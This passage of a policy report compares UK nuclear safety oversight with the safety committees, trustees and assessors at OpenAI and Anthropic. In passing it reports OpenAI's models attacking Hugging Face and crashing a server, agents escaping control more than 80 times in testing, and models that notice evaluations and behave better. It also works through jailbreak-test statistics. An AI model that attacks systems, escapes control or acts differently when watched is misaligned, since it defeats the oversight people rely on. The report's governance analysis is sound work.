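| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Foundation only | Probably | No |
| Paul Christiano | US government adviser who worked at OpenAI until 2021 | Foundation only | Probably, but not as the only independent member | No |
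| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, an OpenAI customer | Both | No | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general and former head of US Cyber Command | Both | No | No |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Both | No | No |

D'Angelo is the clearest case, and being a director of the corporation is enough for him to fail ONR's test. Not For Private Gain also describes Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, as a major OpenAI customer. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, adds that he holds shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Delaying a model could deprive Quora of a product its customers want and reduce OpenAI's need for what Cerebras sells. ONR's test does not require proof of bad behaviour, and neither tie shows that D'Angelo has voted with his own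 investments in mind.

Nakasone and Seligman fail ONR's rule only because they are directors of the corporation. Not For Private Gain found that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and neither was among the six. They would count as independent directors under ordinary company law, since they do not work for the company. ONR's rule is stricter because any director shares responsibility for the company's success and so has a stake in the decisions under review.

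Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. As an observer at the corporation's board meetings, he sees the safety information its directors receive, but he has no vote. A campaign group's list of six directors with commercial ties does not include him, though the list is not a full declaration of interests. If he has no other benefit from the corporation, he passes the test on the narrower reading.

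Christiano has a similar seat, with a non-voting observer's place on the corporation's board. His past is more complicated because from 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The closest nuclear rule, on retired staff, would let him serve as long as somebody else was independent too. The Foundation's announcement does not mention whether he kept any shares from his time at the company. ONR would want to know, since shares would be a benefit beyond the fee.

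He also has a government job, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models. In that role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals protect the government from an adviser who might favour OpenAI or be hard on its competitors, and they do not limit his work for the SSC. His government salary does not count against him under ONR's test because it does not come from OpenAI. He may still know confidential information about other developers' models from earlier evaluations, and the SSC would need a rule for handling it when it becomes relevant.

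Whether Kolter and Christiano count as independent depends on whether a director of the parent body is treated as a director of the company. ONR's guidance allows members from a sister company but does not mention directors of a parent. The case for counting them as independent is that the Foundation's directors owe their duties to its mission and to the public, and these two have no vote on the corporation's business. But the Foundation controls the corporation and owns a stake in it that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. The Foundation's grants to medical research and other causes depend largely on that stake, so a director who halted a major release might reduce the money available for the charity's own work, even if they lost nothing personally.

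It is probably fairest to treat Kolter and Christiano like members from a sister company. They could then count as independent, but the committee would also need members from outside the corporate group to balance them, and it has none. If directors of the parent count as insiders, the SSC has no independent members and could not hold a valid meeting under condition 13. Replacing individual members would not help, because any committee made up of the Foundation's directors would fail for the same reason.

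The SSC is also two members short of the nuclear minimum of seven. With five members and a quorum of five, it would have to cancel meetings whenever a member was ill or travelling.

OpenAI has at least reduced the overlap between its two boards. In early September 2026, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The agreements with the attorneys general required the Foundation to have a second director who was not on the corporation's board by late October. Christiano's appointment on 9 September met that requirement about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges this but calls it the bare minimum. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit only on its board.

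For safety decisions, the balance within the SSC matters more than the balance of the whole board, and the two nonprofit-only directors are still outnumbered three to two on the SSC. A nuclear committee can manage with a minority of independents because it only gives advice. If one of them disagrees with everyone else, the chair records the disagreement and ONR can read about it. The SSC can halt a release, so being outvoted has more serious consequences. Outsiders cannot tell from the published documents whether Kolter and Christiano could stop a release that the three directors of the corporation wanted.

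### Anthropic's trustees and its scaling officer

On paper, the trustees of the LTBT easily pass the financial part of the test. When the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Anthropic explained that the trustees own no shares in the company, take no part of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is worded slightly more cautiously, describing the Trust as "intended to operate" as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees.

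In October 2026 the other trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat was empty, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

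Cuéllar's move shows why ONR asks whether a member is likely to benefit. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has something to lose by opposing its managers, even if he owns no shares. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's work, and he may have had no plans to work there until shortly before he left. But other trustees now know that a senior post at Anthropic is a possible next step. Barring trustees from working for the company for a year or two after they step down would mostly solve the problem. The protocols for outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the idea is not new to AI developers.

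Two other arrangements would interest an inspector. Anthropic said that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research as well as serving as a trustee. Occasional advice to the company's researchers is harmless, but a trustee who advised them often would start to resemble a consultant, and ONR does not count consultants as independent. Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to a new fund that will donate to philanthropic organisations. If the fund supported a charity or think tank that a trustee runs, the trustee would benefit indirectly from Anthropic. Requiring trustees to declare such grants and stay out of related decisions would be enough in most cases.

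Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and vote on who serves next, as loops notes. This protects them from the company's managers better than the nuclear system, in which managers appoint the committee. However, a one-year term leaves little time to learn how a company works, and a trustee who annoys the others can lose the seat quickly. The trust agreement is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it has any rules on conflicts of interest beyond the ones Anthropic has described.

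Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is a company executive and clearly fails ONR's test as an employee, whatever the officer's character or pay. Owning company shares would be a second reason, particularly now that the public can trade them and a delayed release might lower their price. The RSO can still be suitable for safety work, since nuclear committees need internal members who know the plant, but the RSO's agreement to a release cannot count as independent challenge. Anthropic could make honest disagreement easier by letting the board's safety and risk committee decide the officer's pay and any dismissal, and by not tying bonuses to release dates.

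### Papers, staff and time

A committee of independent experts can still be useless if it gets a 300-page report the night before a meeting. ONR expects licensees to keep a schedule of what will go to the committee and when, and to distinguish papers that need advice from those that are only for information. A secretariat manages the schedule and makes sure that the people writing the papers have agreed to the deadlines. It also tracks members' requests and outstanding promises from earlier meetings. The committee reviews the schedule so members can notice if something important is missing.

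The guidance does not say how many days members should have to read. For a new AI model, a sensible schedule would start with the planned dates of the main tests and leave a fixed period between the final results and the decision. Otherwise, if a test finished two weeks late, the reviewers would probably lose those two weeks.

The SSC seems to have run into something like this. Kolter testified in May 2026 that, besides formally requesting a delay twice, the committee had many times asked for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests had delayed models. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Members notice gaps and get answers, which is reassuring. But if the same kinds of data are often missing, a good secretariat could ask for them weeks earlier, and the committee would have to hold up fewer releases at the last moment.

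Members also need to know about things that nobody plans to submit for review. A nuclear committee should look at safety performance measures, the state of suppliers and lessons from accidents elsewhere, including those outside the nuclear industry. OpenAI's trouble in the summer of 2026 shows why the SSC needs more than a release schedule, because it involved decisions about whether to keep running tests, not whether to release a model. Before the company's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to one of its tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The company resumed similar tests on 7 July, after the models had crashed an internal server.

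Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC knew about these events before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, which is a reasonable role for an oversight body. But the investigation will probably have to cover what the SSC knew and when, and somebody outside the committee should handle that part.

The amount of work is also a problem. California's attorney general has since sued the Foundation and the corporation, alleging in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Spending just one day on each incident would take a member about four months of full-time work. At least three of the SSC's members also have other jobs: Kolter at his university, D'Angelo at Quora and Christiano in government.

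They appear to have little help. The September 2026 report on the Not For Private Gain website found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. Staff of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and of Encode, two organisations critical of OpenAI, wrote the report. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive. The agreements with the attorneys general require the corporation to give the Foundation the personnel and resources it reasonably needs, but the contract that sets out this support is not public.

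Critics had raised staffing from the start. When the attorneys general announced the agreements, Nathan Calvin of Encode told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if Kolter's group "is actually able to hire staff". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics little encouragement at the trial in which Kolter testified. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so his answer does not prove that the SSC works alone. His description is still odd, because the nonprofit's committee can halt the corporation's releases.

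OpenAI does not appear to have answered the staffing criticism in public. Its first annual report on progress towards its mission was due around the end of October 2026 under the agreements, but does not appear to have come out by early December. The SSC may well have analysts whom OpenAI has never mentioned, or borrow people from the company's safety teams. The critics have asked for numbers, and OpenAI could settle much of the argument by stating how many people work for the committee.

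Borrowing staff from the corporation would create another problem, because an analyst on loan would eventually return to managers whose release she may have helped delay. The Foundation could avoid this by hiring its own people, and it can afford to. As of March 2026, it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Ten specialists at $1 million each, a generous allowance even for AI researchers, would cost 1% of that.

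### Independence and knowledge

ONR's test covers ties to the licensee, not to the nuclear industry as a whole. All ten members at Sizewell C had worked in nuclear power or its regulation, and ONR considered this a strength. Nuclear operators can draw on other companies, retired engineers and former inspectors, most of whom have little to gain if a particular station opens late.

AI developers can't copy ONR's financial test directly, because they compete for the same customers and researchers. An engineer from Google would pass the test for OpenAI's committee, yet Google might profit if OpenAI delayed a model. An AI version therefore has to cover benefits from competitors too. That shrinks an already small pool of experts, because many people who understand the most advanced models work or used to work for the companies that build them, or own shares in one.

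Christiano's career shows how small the pool of qualified candidates is. He led a research team at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit research centre, served as a trustee of Anthropic's LTBT until April 2024 and then evaluated models for the US government before joining the SSC. Kolter knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend the company's launch party in 2015. Such friendships do not appear in a declaration of interests, and excluding everyone who has them would leave hardly anyone with relevant experience.

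Such ties also predict a person's attitude poorly. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, while stressing that these were rough personal judgements. A reviewer who believes this has a strong reason to ask hard questions. Still, ONR is right to base its test on interests rather than opinions, because interests are easier to check and a test of opinions would let a company choose an outspoken critic who owned a lot of its shares.

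The LTBT has made nearly the opposite choice. Anthropic originally wanted trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. After about three years of turnover, the trustees are people distinguished in health, security, economics and physics, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. They can probably judge well whether someone would make a responsible director, which is the Trust's main job. If they had to judge a disputed safety test, they would need someone to explain it, and the most convenient person to ask would be an Anthropic employee.

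When a committee can halt a release, independence should probably be the first requirement for its voting members, because expert staff can fill gaps in members' knowledge but cannot remove their financial interest in the decision. Members who understand nothing about the subject, however, will simply believe their staff. At least two voting members should therefore be able to read the test results themselves, so that the committee doesn't have to rely on one member's word. Company insiders could attend to explain how things work in practice and answer questions, but not vote.

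Former employees of AI developers could fill many staff posts if they had sold their shares and waited a year or two before starting. Retired safety specialists from aviation, medicine or nuclear power could serve as voting members. They would need time to learn about AI models, but they already know how people in an organisation persuade themselves to ignore a warning.

Christiano wants outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. A developer could apply this to its safety committee by publishing the members' names, financial interests and attendance, and the number of staff who work for them. ONR suggests that a licensee invite a member of another licensee's committee to watch a meeting and compare notes. Competing AI developers would worry about revealing their secrets to each other, but a retired member of a nuclear safety committee could do this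 just as well.

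## Checking the safety case separately from its authors

Even a well-staffed committee cannot rework the calculations behind every paper it receives. UK nuclear operators give that job to independent assessors, who go through a safety case in detail before the nuclear safety committee discusses it. The regulator, ONR, expects these assessors to be independent of both the people who produced the safety case and the people who run the plant, according to *LC 14*, its 2026 inspection guide to the licence condition on safety cases.

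The authors' colleagues normally peer review the safety case too, checking that it identifies the hazards properly, makes acceptable assumptions and uses recognised methods. This catches many mistakes with little effort, but the colleagues tend to share the authors' training, deadlines and blind spots. The independent assessors have to judge whether the argument as a whole is sound.

### From appointment to final statement

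Licensees write their own procedures for this. For the imaginary cooling pumps, a procedure that met ONR's expectations might go like this.

The licensee names an assessor while the project team is still working out its approach. She can then set aside time and learn how the old pumps work, but she stays out of discussions about which design to choose, because suggesting one would disqualify her. ONR wants independent challenge early enough for managers to consider the result and change their plans, which is hardly possible if the assessor first hears about the pumps a week before the outage.

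She reads the safety case, the peer reviewers' comments, and the calculations and test records behind it. Since she cannot recheck everything, she picks the claims that matter most and traces each to its evidence. Suppose one claim is that the pumps restart within 30 seconds of a power cut. She finds the test, checks that it used the same pump and control software, and asks the operators whether 30 seconds fits with everything else they have to do at that point. ONR also expects licensees to track how a new safety case affects existing ones, so she looks for other safety cases that relied on the old pumps.

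The assessor puts her comments in writing and grades them by their importance to safety. The authors answer each one by supplying more evidence, changing the safety case or explaining why it can stay as it is. Inspectors look at how the licensee has "considered, captured and sentenced" such findings; sentencing a finding means making a formal decision about it. The assessor should close each comment, because an author would be judging his own reply. ONR wants follow-up checks to confirm both that staff completed the agreed action and that it solved the problem. For example, an engineer might install a new alarm on time but leave it too quiet to hear.

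A useful final statement gives the assessor's judgement and lists what she read, which parts she only sampled, and which comments are still open. If it recorded only "no objections", the nuclear safety committee could not tell whether she had spent a month on the assessment or an afternoon. The statement goes to the manager responsible for the proposal and, for the most hazardous changes, to the committee along with the safety case. Under condition 14, ONR can also require copies of the documents.

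### Who may do the assessment

ONR's three conditions for independent challenge also apply to assessors. Under a fourth condition, people may not assess their own work. The examples on the right are invented.

| ONR's condition | Someone at an AI developer who would fail it |
|---|---|
| No line responsibility for the activity | The manager of the team that is launching the model |
| No vested interest in it | A researcher whose bonus depends on the launch date |
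| No earlier part in developing the ideas or decisions | An engineer who suggested one of the safeguards in a planning meeting |
| No assessing of one's own work | A tester who ran the experiments that the safety case relies on |

These conditions concern the assessor's relationship to the activity and are looser than the rules for independent committee members. An employee from another department can therefore assess a safety case. Nuclear operators accept this because the assessor is one check among several and few outsiders know a particular plant well enough to assess it.

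AI developers would find the condition on vested interests hardest to meet. A month's delay in putting a set of pumps into service barely changes a nuclear engineer's pay, but many employees of AI developers own shares whose value could change with a major release. Read strictly, the condition would rule out nearly everyone at the company. A developer could pay a small group of assessors entirely in cash, or bring in outsiders for its most dangerous models and accept a weaker standard for the rest.

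ONR also wants assessors who know enough to challenge the reasoning and have the standing to give directors their views with authority. A new graduate from another department could meet all four conditions for independence and still miss important problems.

### How the check failed on the Nimrod

A military aviation case shows how an independent check can look complete when hardly anyone has done it. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot air duct. The crew could not get to that part of the aircraft, which had no fire protection, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

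The aircraft had a safety case, produced between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, did the first two phases, a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. This resembles the nuclear arrangement, with an author, an owner and a separate checker. Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, investigated the loss for 20 months, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), that October. Its summary appears in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

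BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some in both groups, including the fire risk from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job properly, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately kept quiet about how many hazards remained. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important of these meetings and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

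The Ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully either. It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the safety case, without enough supervision. When it dealt with the outstanding hazards itself, it classed the fire risk from the duct as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The project team had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser, and QinetiQ had never clarified its role. Yet by 2005 the files contained reports from the manufacturer, a record of handover meetings and an independent adviser's approval. In such an arrangement, each organisation can easily assume that another has read the reports.

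QinetiQ was a separate company and, according to Haddon-Cave, had not written the reports it approved. More independence would therefore have helped less than rules requiring the adviser to show what work it had done. If the adviser's statement had to list every document the adviser had read, QinetiQ would have had to submit an empty list or lie. If the statement also had to give the number of open hazards, the Ministry would almost certainly have noticed how many there were.

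Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. He thought they should have taken the rupture of a hot air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 as a warning. AI developers could make the same mistake when a new model resembles one that customers have used for months without a disaster.

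The Nimrod accident is only one case, and budget cuts and repeated reorganisations at the Ministry contributed to it, so it doesn't show how often independent checks fail. But the nuclear industry has taken its lessons seriously. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained them to engineers at a conference on nuclear safety cases, and ONR tells inspectors to look for them in licensees' arrangements.

### Who checks the argument at Anthropic

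Anthropic has come fairly close to independent assessment with its risk reports. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that its models, acting on their own, could contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety work, reviewed the report. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also reviewed it, and agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning.

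Published disagreement of this kind is valuable because readers can see that the reviewer followed the argument instead of just approving the result. The internal reviewers had a separate role from the authors, which meets part of ONR's test, but they worked for the same company and might own its shares. METR had no such stake, but an outside group depends on developers for access to their models and may worry that it won't be invited back after a harsh review.

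The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 required the company to publish risk reports regularly and to get outside review of some of them. The reviewers had to be free of major conflicts of interest and see the text with few or no redactions.

Anthropic also publishes system cards, which describe how it tested a new model and what it found. Some include results from outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute. These testers run their own experiments, which can find dangers that the company missed. They do not necessarily judge whether the company's conclusion follows from all the evidence, and a nuclear operator would also want someone to do that.

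### OpenAI's safety cases and the dispute over its Preparedness team

OpenAI has a safety case programme, but little is public about it. Jasmine Wang co-led it after returning to the company in 2025, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote this letter to OpenAI's safety bodies after the company dismissed all three in October 2026. The letter does not describe what the programme's staff did. If they wrote safety cases, somebody else would have to check their work. If they reviewed what other teams wrote, they may have been the nearest thing OpenAI had to independent assessors.

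The obvious alternative is OpenAI's Preparedness team, but it was reportedly closed in July 2026. OpenAI denies this. The *Financial Times* reported in August that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for hacking (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before a planned sale of shares to the public.

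OpenAI rejected this account the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, which admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the claim but attributed it to other reports, so it is not separate confirmation.

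Both accounts describe specialists dealing with different dangers, but they differ on whether those specialists still count as a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain presumably does, since all the specialists report to Jain, but a head of safety has plenty of other work. The risk is that the specialists miss a danger that spans two of their fields, such as a model that could break into a laboratory's computers and also explain what to do with the biological data it found there.

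The team was never an independent assessor by nuclear standards. Constantin describes it as both assessing the risks and designing ways to contain them, so it could not have judged its own safeguards independently. If OpenAI did break up the team, that would have weakened the writing of its safety cases more than the checking of them. The Safety Advisory Group would still have reviewed the results, with the same weaknesses in its independence as before.

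Licence condition 36 requires a nuclear licensee to control changes to its organisation that may affect safety, and ONR applies this to the people who provide advice and independent challenge. Before dividing the team by subject, a licensee would have examined what might go wrong and kept a record to show inspectors. An AI developer could do the same in a few pages, and publishing them would have made the argument about the word "disbanded" much less important.

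### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators what Korbak and colleagues call "ongoing, employee-like access". This could be much better than sending outsiders a finished report, because evaluators who can read internal documents and talk to the staff who ran the tests can find out what a report left out, something QinetiQ's representative at the Nimrod handover never did.

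METR had already worked with OpenAI on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI, described the investigation as unprecedented and said OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it. He and his two colleagues wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

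OpenAI has not abandoned outside assessment, since it published its account of a first phase of embedded assessments in November, but the value of the promise depends on what "employee-like" includes. Most employees cannot read everything in their company, and no employer lets them publish whatever they like. An outside assessor needs more freedom than that in some respects:

- She should choose which documents to read and which staff to interview, without a manager in the room.
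- She should see the safety case before the company decides on a release, with enough time left for her comments to change it.
- She should be able to publish her conclusion without OpenAI's approval, apart from redactions for security or trade secrets, and to disclose when a redaction hides something that affected her judgement.

Staff who talk to the assessor also need written rules about what they may tell her. If they have to guess, most will sensibly say very little.

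### Internal audit and outside compliance reviews

Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has proposed that AI developers adopt the three lines of defence, a structure used in banking and other industries. The first line is the people who create and manage the risks, such as researchers and product managers. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who help and monitor the first. The third line is internal audit, a department that examines whether the other two are working and reports directly to the board of directors.

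Nuclear operators use a similar arrangement. The Safety Directors Forum distinguishes teams that own and manage risk, functions that set policy and oversee compliance, and truly independent functions such as internal audit. The independent functions should check how well the less independent ones do their job. The forum advises companies to map out fully who checks what, because directors otherwise struggle to see where their assurance comes from. Schuett similarly argues that the three lines could help AI developers find risks that nobody covers and help their boards oversee management.

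Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first published in 2023, concentrates on the third line. He argues that board members hear about risk mainly from the managers they are meant to oversee. Auditors who report to the board can tell it whether the company's risk management works as described, and they can also receive complaints from whistleblowers. He acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers may capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. Recognising bad practice is a serious difficulty in AI, where people still disagree about what good practice is.

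An audit department would not replace independent assessors, because auditors mostly examine the process and assessors examine the argument. On the Nimrod, an auditor with no engineering training could have discovered that QinetiQ had not read the reports, but it took someone who understood aircraft to recognise that the hot duct was far too dangerous to call "Tolerable". An AI developer with only an audit department might keep excellent records of a test without noticing that it was badly designed.

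*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood, Schuett and colleagues, considers having an outside organisation check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Outsiders can rarely tell whether developers do. A review could reassure the public and give staff a reason to take the rules seriously. It could also expose secrets, cost money and damage the developer's reputation, although the paper argues that practices from other industries would reduce these problems.

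Compliance reviews are attractive because the reviewer checks a developer against its own written framework and does not have to settle how dangerous AI is. For the same reason, a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The Safety Directors Forum treats compliance as the starting point for judging performance, and expects reviewers to then compare the company with good practice elsewhere. An outside compliance review would be a sensible first step for a developer with no independent checks, but it should not be the only check on a model that might help someone build a weapon.

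### An invented example: 500 attempts and no harmful answers

A developer might want to release a chatbot that could, without safeguards, give dangerous instructions. In the safety case, the authors report that testers tried 500 times to obtain such instructions and that the chatbot refused every time. The authors conclude that the safeguards work, and an assessor has to decide whether the evidence supports that conclusion.

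If the chatbot fails in a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 is (1 − *p*)^500. She first finds the largest *p* that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05 gives *p* of about 0.006, or 0.6%, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts is a quick way to get nearly the same answer.

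At that rate, a million attempts would produce roughly 6,000 harmful answers. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 6,000. A chatbot that failed an average of once per thousand attempts would still have about a 61% chance of completing 500 attempts without a failure. The developer would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure to lower the upper bound to one in 100,000.

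Even the figure of 0.6% depends on assumptions that the safety case may not have stated, so the assessor would next ask:

1. Do the test attempts resemble real ones? If the testers typed 500 blunt requests in English, the result tells her little about users who switch languages, build up to a request over a long conversation or use tricks they found online.
2. Are there really 500 separate attempts? If the testers wrote 50 requests and reworded each one ten times, the evidence may be worth little more than 50 attempts. The upper bound would then be nearly 6%.
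3. Who decided that the answers were harmless, and how often do they get it wrong? If another AI model did the grading and misses one harmful answer in five, the bound rises to about 0.75%, or 7,500 failures in a million.
4. Is this the first set of results? The developer may have found failures in an earlier round, trained the chatbot to refuse those requests and then tested it on the same ones again. A clean second round would mostly show that the chatbot had learned the test.
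5. Did the testers use the version that customers will get, with the same safeguards switched on? A later update or a different setting could change the answers.
6. Could the chatbot tell that it was in a test? Korbak and colleagues mention that AI models have become aware of evaluations, and a model that notices one may behave better than usual.
7. What happens when a user keeps trying? At one failure per thousand attempts, somebody who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.
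8. How much damage can one failure do? Six thousand rude replies would be embarrassing, while a single complete set of instructions for a biological weapon could be a catastrophe.

Suppose the developer answers the first question by admitting that its own staff wrote all the requests in a week. The assessor could then write that the evidence supports a failure rate below about 0.6% for simple requests of the kind tested, but not the claim that the safeguards will stop a determined user. She would leave that comment open until the developer had paid skilled outsiders to attack the chatbot or narrowed the claim to match the test.

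## Deciding which changes need sign-off

A careful safety assessment can take weeks, and a nuclear site changes something nearly every day, so a licensee has to decide which changes need a full assessment. Licence condition 22, on modifications and experiments, requires the licensee to sort changes by their importance to safety.

The condition applies to any modification of existing plant or processes that may affect safety, and to any experiment on them. The licensee must document why each one is safe and, where appropriate, divide the work into stages. ONR can order the licensee to stop, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent to resume.

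The word "experiments" is relevant to AI developers because much of their work with a powerful model before release is testing. A test can be more dangerous than ordinary use, since testers often switch off safeguards to see what the model can do.

### How a licensee grades a change

A change's grade depends on the harm it could do if badly conceived or executed, so its expected benefit does not lower the grade. The new cooling pumps should make the reactor safer, but they still go in the top grade. Cost doesn't determine the grade either. A new office block may cost millions and have no effect on nuclear safety. Changing one number in a reactor's shutdown software may take an engineer about a minute, but the wrong number could be disastrous.

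Licensees choose their own number of grades and their own names for them. A typical scheme looks something like this:

| Grade | What a bad change could cause | Usual review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A serious release of radiation, or the loss of a main protection against one | Independent assessment, then the nuclear safety committee, and often ONR |
| 2 | A significant but more limited hazard | Independent assessment and a senior manager's approval |
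| 3 | A minor effect on safety | A check by a competent colleague and a local manager's approval |
| 4 | No effect on nuclear safety | Ordinary engineering controls |

ONR expects each licensee's procedure to send the most safety-significant modifications to the committee. Licensees have more freedom with the rest, so a grade 2 proposal might go to the committee at one site but not at another.

An engineer in a hurry has a reason to choose a low grade, because it means fewer reviewers and a shorter wait. She might also split a large change into several small ones that each look harmless. Someone outside the project should therefore confirm the grade, and the internal regulator should check a sample of low-graded changes, where mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed. If a change grows after approval, it needs a new grade.

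Managers could also weaken the system by redefining the grades. ONR's guidance makes this harder, because ONR expects licensees to refer their arrangements for meeting the licence conditions, including revisions, to the committee. A licensee that wanted to move pump replacements from grade 1 to grade 2 would have to explain the change to the committee, which would no longer review pump replacements once they were regraded.

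### Hold points and periodic review

A proposal's grade determines who reviews it before work begins. Hold points let people act on what they learn once work is under way. The licensee might replace one of the cooling pumps and run the new one for three days while the remaining old pumps stayed available, with a hold point before anyone removed the second. If the new controls did not work as expected, the reactor would still have the old pumps, which everyone understood.

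The best place for a hold point is just before a step that is hard to reverse. Before the results come in, the licensee should write into the work plan who can release the hold and what evidence that person needs. Otherwise the project team will be tempted to decide that whatever results it gets are good enough.

Grading also assesses changes one at a time, so it can miss their combined effect. Twenty grade 3 changes over several years might together leave operators with less time to respond to a fault, although no reviewer approved such a reduction. Licence condition 15 requires licensees to review and reassess their safety cases periodically, and the full review normally takes place every ten years. It considers the accumulated changes, the ageing of the plant and whether standards have changed. Between full reviews, a licensee may send the committee an annual review of the site.

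A ten-year review interval would be far too long for an AI model, which may be obsolete in one year, but the purpose of the review still applies. Somebody should regularly examine the whole system as it now is, without assuming that it is safe because each change was approved.

### Urgent safety proposals

If operators find a crack in a pipe that feeds the cooling pumps on a Saturday night, the safest repair may be a temporary clamp that would normally count as a grade 1 change. The licensee can then use its faster procedure for urgent safety proposals, in which it phones the committee members it can reach before fitting the clamp and holds the full meeting afterwards.

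ONR expects that the event behind a genuine urgent proposal will probably also fall under licence condition 7, which covers incidents on the site. It wants to be told about the proposal as soon as practicable. The licensee cannot relax the procedure during the emergency, because any alteration has to go to the committee and then to ONR for approval.

If the new pumps arrived a week early and each day of the outage cost money, the licensee would still have to wait for the committee, because ONR does not accept commercial convenience as a reason for urgency. An AI developer could apply the same rule by asking whether a proposal would still be urgent if the developer had no competitors and no customers waiting.

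The route is for making a change quickly. Stopping something that looks dangerous should not need committee approval, so an AI developer should let its on-call staff stop a test first and explain why later.

### What the AI developers' frameworks cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades models by what they can do. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment and for a Critical model during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Until OpenAI has specified the safeguards for Critical models, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

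OpenAI's rules for High models depend on the type of dangerous capability. All High models need security controls during development. Those with High biological or hacking capability also need safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use them. Only those with High hacking capability need safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend, before large-scale use inside the company. Without these safeguards, a model good at hacking might disable the systems meant to contain it.

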